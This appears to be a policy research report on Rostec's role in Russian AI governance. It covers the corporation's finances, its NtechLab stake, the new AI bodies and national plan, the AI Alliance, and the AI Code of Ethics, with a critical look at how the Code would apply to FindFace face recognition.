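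The Russian government's official summary of the July 2026 meeting, *Встреча Михаила Мишустина с генеральным директором государственной корпорации «Ростех» Сергеем Чемезовым* (2026), covers medicines, medical equipment, cars, electric buses, engines, turbines and industrial robots, but not AI. This is some evidence of Rostec's priorities, and it is consistent with 2019, when Rostec left AI out of a list of basic digital technologies. It is weak evidence about actual use of AI, however, because industrial robots and medical equipment can contain AI without anyone presenting them as AI products.

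Money is a more definite constraint. Chemezov told Mishustin that Rostec's revenue rose by 25% in 2025 while its net profit fell by 42%, to 76.4 billion rubles. He said this left Rostec with little money of its own for investment projects, although he expected civilian revenue to grow by around 20% in 2026.

The strategy relies partly on state corporations' own funds. Sber had offered 112 billion rubles for the AI roadmap to 2024, more than Rostec's profit for 2025. The comparison is rough because Sber's sum covered several years, but Rostec could not finance a national AI programme in the same way.

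Rostec's best-known link to an AI company is its stake in NtechLab. Gateway House reports that NtechLab's facial recognition systems cover most Russian regions and that Rostec owns 12.5% of the company. Its source for the stake is Rostec's original announcement that it would invest, which does not show that Rostec still held the full stake in 2026. Even with the full 12.5%, Rostec would be a minority investor with limited control over what NtechLab develops.

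AI in weapons has a different main customer, the Defence Ministry. It buys through the state defence order, the government's programme of military purchases, which the federal budget funds. In July 2026, Chemezov mentioned contracts under this order, alongside civilian ones, as a source of Rostec's revenue. The developer of a drone or missile can use the contract for the weapon to pay for its AI, without money from the AI Federal Project. The state does not publish enough detail to show how much it spends on AI this way, so Rostec's military AI work could be much larger than its civilian AI work.

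### Who sits on the new AI bodies

Russia reorganised the management of AI policy in 2025 and 2026. Neither Rostec nor Chemezov appears among the known members of the new bodies:

| Body | Formed | Who leads it | Companies among known members |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Development Centre under the government | Decision in June 2025 | Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Grigorenko at the outset | None known |
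| Presidential commission on AI | February 2026 | Maxim Oreshkin, of the presidential administration, with Grigorenko until November 2026 and then Chernyshenko | Sber and Yandex |
| Government subcommittee on AI | March 2026 | Grigorenko, then Chernyshenko | None known |

The centre's job is to select successful AI systems and help others copy them, according to www1.ru's *Artificial Intelligence Development Center to be Established under the Government* (2025). The presidential commission is the senior body. Meduza's *Putin appoints FSB chief, defense minister, and his ex-bodyguard* (2026) names ten members, including Gref, Defence Minister Andrei Belousov, the head of the FSB security service and a former Yandex executive.

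Chemezov is not on that list, but the list may be incomplete, because it also omits two people who attended the commission's second meeting on 15 July 2026: the industry minister, Anton Alikhanov, and the head of the online retailer Wildberries, Tatyana Kim. The photo captions in the Kremlin's *Заседание Комиссии по вопросам развития технологий искусственного интеллекта* (July 2026) name them along with Gref. In its account of the first meeting, in May, the Kremlin singled out Sber and Yandex for having AI products among the best in the world. If Rostec has a seat, it has had a much lower profile than either company.

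Rostec's absence from the government subcommittee is less telling. *The Russian government has established a subcommittee* (2026), a summary by the law firm KKMP, lists only members from ministries, the FSB and the authorities of Moscow and Moscow region. Sber is also absent, although Gref co-chaired the 2019 subcommittee. Rostec could still make its case through Alikhanov, whose ministry is responsible for several of its technology areas, or through the Defence Ministry's representative.

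Personnel changes have since brought Sber closer to the officials in charge. Grigorenko left the government in October 2026 and became a deputy chairman of Sber's management board, according to *Kommersant*'s *Путин включил Чернышенко в комиссию по вопросам ИИ* (2026). On 26 November Putin made Chernyshenko co-chair of the presidential commission in Grigorenko's place. Life.ru's *Путин изменил состав комиссии по ИИ* (2026) reports that Chernyshenko also took over the government subcommittee. He knows Rostec's work well, though, having presented its 5G roadmap in 2020.

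### The national plan and the next strategy

The new bodies' main task in 2026 was a national plan for adopting AI. Putin ordered the plan on 3 January, after Sber's annual AI conference. It is to cover the economy, social services and public administration from 2027 to 2030, at federal and regional level. KKMP's *Establishment of a headquarters in Russia to lead the AI industry* describes it as a plan for generative AI in particular, with separate work for individual industries and regions.

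Grigorenko said on 8 October that the government would adopt the plan by the end of the month. But on 24 November Mishustin was still presenting a draft, according to Vesti's *В России подготовили национальный план по внедрению искусственного интеллекта* (2026). He said the plan would cut companies' costs, improve goods and services and make Russian industries more competitive. He also called for wider use of AI agents, which can carry out complex tasks in many steps. None of these aims includes a particular role for Rostec.

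Mishustin claimed that Russia had the whole technological chain needed to create world-class AI models. This is doubtful for hardware, since the presidential commission was still working on the supply of electronic components.

Two days later, at Sber's 2026 conference, Putin proposed updating the strategy and adjusting the national plan. He argued that AI had become much more autonomous and that Russia should reorganise management, production, the economy and social services so that people and autonomous systems could work together. According to Moskva News Agency's *Комиссии по ИИ созданы в 89 регионах России*, Chernyshenko's office also said an update would come soon.

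The strategy's end date is now unclear. *Kommersant*'s *Путин предложил обновить национальную стратегию по ИИ* (2026) gives it as 2036, although the official title it cites has 2030. The news agency Prime also uses 2036 in *Чернышенко анонсировал актуализацию стратегии развития ИИ в России* (2026), in which Chernyshenko repeats the 11.2 trillion ruble target for 2030. The update may be meant to extend the strategy.

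The emphasis on adoption could make Rostec more important than it was in 2019, but mainly as a customer, because it has factories to reorganise and Sber and Yandex have the models. A bill that the State Duma passed in July 2026 may influence which models Rostec buys. According to Gateway House, models that pass a state security check and qualify as "trusted" will get preferential access to state procurement. Rostec would still have to pay to install and adapt them, and on Chemezov's figures its own profits could not easily cover this.

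## Rostec, the AI Alliance and the Code of Ethics

Large companies influence Russian AI policy through the AI Alliance, but Rostec was not a founding member. Gref announced the alliance in November 2019 with six members: Sber, Yandex, the internet company Mail.ru Group (now VK), the oil company Gazprom Neft, the mobile operator MTS and the Russian Direct Investment Fund.

Four of the six had already worked together on the National AI Strategy. Markotkin and Chernenko (Carnegie Moscow Center, 2020) report that Sber coordinated the drafting and involved Yandex, Mail.ru Group and Gazprom Neft. The strategy called for such an association, so these companies had in effect helped create a role for themselves. Rostec had no known part in the drafting, which may be enough to explain its absence from the Alliance.

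### How the Alliance works

The Economy Ministry was to supervise the Alliance, but the Alliance's members fund it. Kirill Bulatov, its head in 2020, said in an interview on the Alliance's website that it did not seek state money. Sber has the strongest position. Alexander Vedyakhin, first deputy chairman of its management board, chairs the Alliance's supervisory board, whose members also include Alexander Krainov of Yandex and Artem Petrov of the agricultural group Rusagro. Valeria Vorobyova, the Alliance's chief executive since March 2025, previously ran the Economy Ministry department that oversaw the strategy and the AI Federal Project.

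The founders wanted simpler procedures for introducing AI and a say in the rules on driverless vehicles and on industrial and personal data. A year after the launch, Petrella and colleagues saw "little visible cooperation" between the members. The only success they named was lobbying for experimental legal regimes, or "regulatory sandboxes", which relax particular laws so that companies can test new technology. The regimes became available in January 2021. Rostec was not a founder, but it has benefited because one such regime covers its IoMT.Istok patient-monitoring system.

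The Alliance now rates more than 200 universities on how well they teach AI, and it helped produce a set of school textbooks. Researchers from Sber, MTS and two universities used the Alliance as the platform for MERA, a set of tests for Russian-language models. RUSSOFT's *Russia's AI Alliance launches training programs, contests and an investment platform* describes plans for a platform to connect AI developers with investors and customers. But most of this work is education and shared standards. The members still develop competing language models, and AI Alliance Russia's *Members of the AI Alliance are laying* (2026) lists separate model families from Yandex and T-Bank. The early criticism therefore remains partly valid.

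The Alliance's influence on legislation is harder to measure. In AI Alliance Russia's *The AI Alliance serves as a mechanism for accelerating the adoption of* (2026), Vedyakhin credits the Alliance with an important role in drafting the AI bill that the State Duma passed that July, because it presented business's joint position. He is not a neutral judge, and he does not name a provision that changed as a result.

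It is unclear whether Rostec or any of its companies has joined the Alliance since 2019. As of August 2026, the Alliance's website named only some participants, ending the list with "and others". The site also quotes eight "Alliance leaders" on the revised strategy, including managers from the steelmaker Severstal, the petrochemicals company Sibur and the fertiliser producer Uralchem, but nobody from Rostec. Rostec does not seem to have a prominent place in the Alliance, though other manufacturers evidently do.

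The Alliance's six industry clubs, where companies agree on common approaches to AI, also offer Rostec little. They cover finance, agribusiness, transport and logistics, telecoms and IT, health care, and construction, but not mechanical engineering or electronics. The telecoms club would suit Rostec's work on network equipment, but Rostelecom chairs it.

### The text of the Code of Ethics

Putin called for a code of AI ethics in December 2020. The Alliance wrote it with the Economy Ministry and the government's Analytical Center, according to TASS's *First code of ethics of artificial intelligence signed in Russia*, and opened it for signature on 26 October 2021. The six founders signed that day, as did Rostelecom, Rosatom, the Skolkovo technology foundation, the security company InfoWatch and the property platform Cian.

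The Russian text of the Code groups its rules under six principles:

1. The main priority in developing AI is to protect people's rights and interests.
2. Those who create and use AI must recognise their responsibility.
3. A human being or a legal entity always answers for the consequences.
4. Organisations should use AI for its intended purpose and where it benefits people.
5. The development of the technology matters more than competition between companies.
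6. Information about what AI can do, and about its risks, should be as open and truthful as possible.

The detailed rules vary in strength. Signatories "must" protect personal data and leave moral choices to humans, but the Code only recommends that they assess risks and tell users they are dealing with AI. Some of the stricter rules are also narrow. The discrimination rule covers only intentional discrimination and exempts openly declared rules that treat groups of users differently.

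An organisation joins the Code by applying to a commission, and the Alliance provides the commission's secretariat. The organisation should then appoint an ethics officer, preferably at once or within two months, who is responsible for applying the Code and answering questions about it. It may also set up an internal ethics committee or voluntarily have its systems certified. The commission keeps a public register of signatories.

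The Code contains no penalties, such as fines or expulsion, and does not require signatories to undergo audits or publish reports. The only possible reward is that the Code allows others to take a company's participation into account when they offer it support or do business with it. This could be an incentive for a company that depends on state subsidies, though it is unclear whether any ministry has done this.

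### The exclusion of military AI

The Code's recommendations apply to AI systems used "exclusively" for civilian purposes, which the text equates with non-military ones. Its ban on AI intended to harm people therefore does not extend to military systems, which avoids the contradiction in the National AI Strategy.

The exclusion puts a large part of Rostec's business outside the Code, including the work on AI weapons at Kalashnikov and Rostec's other arms makers. The Code does cover a driverless Kamaz truck built for a civilian haulier. Products with both civilian and military customers are harder to classify. If the army buys the same truck, the system is no longer used exclusively for civilian purposes, and on a literal reading the Code might stop applying to it, even in civilian use. A more sensible reading would judge each use separately, but the text is unclear on this point. The summary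 in AI Alliance Russia's *AI Ethics Code* refers instead to "civil developments", which suggests that a system's original purpose could count as well as its later use.

The exclusion does not stop an arms manufacturer from signing. Rostec could have signed on the same terms as Rosatom, another state corporation, which runs Russia's nuclear weapons complex and was among the first signatories.

### Rostec and the register of signatories

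Rostec itself does not appear in either of two versions of the register, from about November 2023 and October 2025. Several companies connected with it do:

| Organisation | Connection with Rostec | 2023 register | 2025 register |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rostec | The corporation itself | Not listed | Not listed |
| NtechLab | Minority stake bought in 2018 | Not listed | Listed |
| Kamaz Digital Platform | Part of Kamaz, in which Rostec has a stake | Listed | Listed |
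| Istok, Platan, Information Telecommunication Technologies, Penza Research Electrotechnical Institute | Probably Rostec companies | Listed | Listed |

NtechLab therefore probably signed between the two dates, and the others by late 2023. Rostekhnadzor, which is in the 2023 register, is the state's industrial safety regulator and is unrelated to Rostec.

These signatures do not commit Rostec. Each organisation appears to join only for itself, since the 2025 register lists Gazprom separately from Gazprom Neft, and Sber separately from its medical AI company. A signature by Rostec would not necessarily bind its enterprises either.

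There is no known record of Rostec signing the Code, but that does not mean it refused. It may have signed after October 2025, or left the decision to the companies that build AI systems. The 2025 register is also incomplete. It lists about 450 names, although the Code had 820 signatories by September 2024, and it omits regional ministries that were in the earlier version. Rostec's absence is still some evidence that it had not signed, because Rosatom appears in both versions.

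Part of the gap in numbers comes from a mass signing in September 2024, when 423 organisations joined in one day. Most joined through two industry associations, RUSSOFT, which represents software companies, and a group of AI laboratories. The register lists each association as a single entry, so a Rostec software company could be among RUSSOFT's members without appearing by name.

It is unclear what the Rostec-connected companies did after signing, including whether they appointed ethics officers or adopted internal rules. No one on the commission's published membership list represents Rostec, though a Rosatom employee is in the working group on best practices.

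### Whether the Code changes conduct

The best argument for a voluntary code is that it can change a company's routines. Engineers can consult an ethics officer before a product goes on sale. Global Digital Forum's *From Principles to Practice*, an openly promotional text, treats these officers as a distinctive feature of the Russian approach. The commission has also published recommendations on driverless cars and the transparency of algorithms, and the public can report unethical uses of AI to it. Natalya Kasperskaya, the president of InfoWatch, which was one of the first companies to sign the Code, said in TASS's *AI Code of Ethics will help eliminate risks linked with use of* that companies had developed and signed it to remove some of the risks of AI.

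Voluntary rules can also lead to binding ones. Irina Rukavishnikova, a member of Russia's upper house of parliament, argued in 2024 that growing participation was making the Code's norms universal and that they could become the basis for federal laws. This is plausible, particularly as the Alliance says it helped with the AI bill, but the bill's known provisions do not obviously come from the Code. According to Gateway House, the bill requires AI systems to conform to "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values", which include human rights and dignity but also patriotism and service to the country. The Code mentions preserving spiritual and moral values, but as one consideration among many.

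Ludmila Bogatyreva of the communications agency Polylog criticized the Code's wording in TASS's *Code of AI ethics does not contain exact technology definitions*. She pointed out that the Code calls for human supervision where this is "reasonably applicable", and questioned how anyone would decide when it is. A company could sign, supervise very little and still claim to comply. Anna Serebryanikova, president of the Big Data Association, supported self-regulation but told TASS on the day of the signing that written norms would hardly improve anything unless companies and the government changed their processes.

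The number of signatories, 1,294 by the Code website's latest count, does not resolve either of them. AI Alliance Russia's *TechCongress hosts mass signing of AI code of ethics* (2024) explains that organisations joining through an association become "associate" signatories, which declare support for the Code but take no part in the system of ethics officers or the commission's work. Roughly half of all signatories were in this category after the mass signing, so the strongest argument for the Code, the ethics officer, does not apply to them.

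Checking what signatories do would provide better evidence. A working group is responsible for setting criteria and assessing compliance, but five years after the Code opened for signature there are no known results. The group's listed members come from signatories, including Sber and the software company Naumen, so the signatories would be assessing themselves. Until someone publishes an assessment, Serebryanikova's doubt seems more reasonable. The Code may have changed practice in individual companies, but there is no good evidence that it has done so generally.

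### Face recognition as a test case

NtechLab's face-recognition software, FindFace, is a useful test because it is sold for police work, a non-military use that can still cause harm. FindFace reportedly led to the detention of almost 180 people at the 2018 football World Cup. Police later tested it in body cameras, and in 2019 NtechLab partnered with the Chinese company Dahua to develop a camera for law enforcement in both countries.

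Rostec was an active investor in NtechLab, at least at first. According to Petrella and colleagues, Rostec's director of special assignments became head of NtechLab's board, and Rostec sold FindFace to several parts of the security apparatus. A Rostec representative said that access to the software would help the corporation carry out some of its digital roadmaps.

The Code covers police use of the software because it is not military, but it would not cover the same software at an army base. The most relevant rule, on human oversight, is that an officer should be able to check a match and overrule the system before it leads to a detention, where this is "reasonably applicable". A person or organisation, not the algorithm, must also answer for a wrongful detention. The Code recommends, but does not require, that NtechLab assess the effect on people's rights and that critical systems be assessed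 independently.

Other rules that sound relevant turn out to be weak:

- **Discrimination.** If the software misidentified members of one ethnic group more often by accident, this would not break the rule, which covers only intentional discrimination. Deliberately using it to pick out people by their political views would be a clearer breach, but the police choose whom to search for, and NtechLab's signature does not bind them.
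- **Disclosure.** The Code recommends telling "users" that they are interacting with AI and letting them stop. The user of FindFace is the police officer, and a passer-by on camera has no practical way to opt out.
- **Harm.** The ban covers harm to life, health, property and the environment. It does not mention loss of liberty, which is the main danger here.
- **Personal data.** Signatories must follow Russian law, so the Code adds little protection where the law already allows the police to collect and search images.

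The Code would therefore support a demand for human checks on FindFace's matches, but it would not prevent the police from using the software for mass surveillance. NtechLab was also not yet in the register five years after the World Cup. The Code's definition of participants is broad enough to include companies that supply AI systems made by others, so Rostec would have had its own duties as a seller if it had signed.
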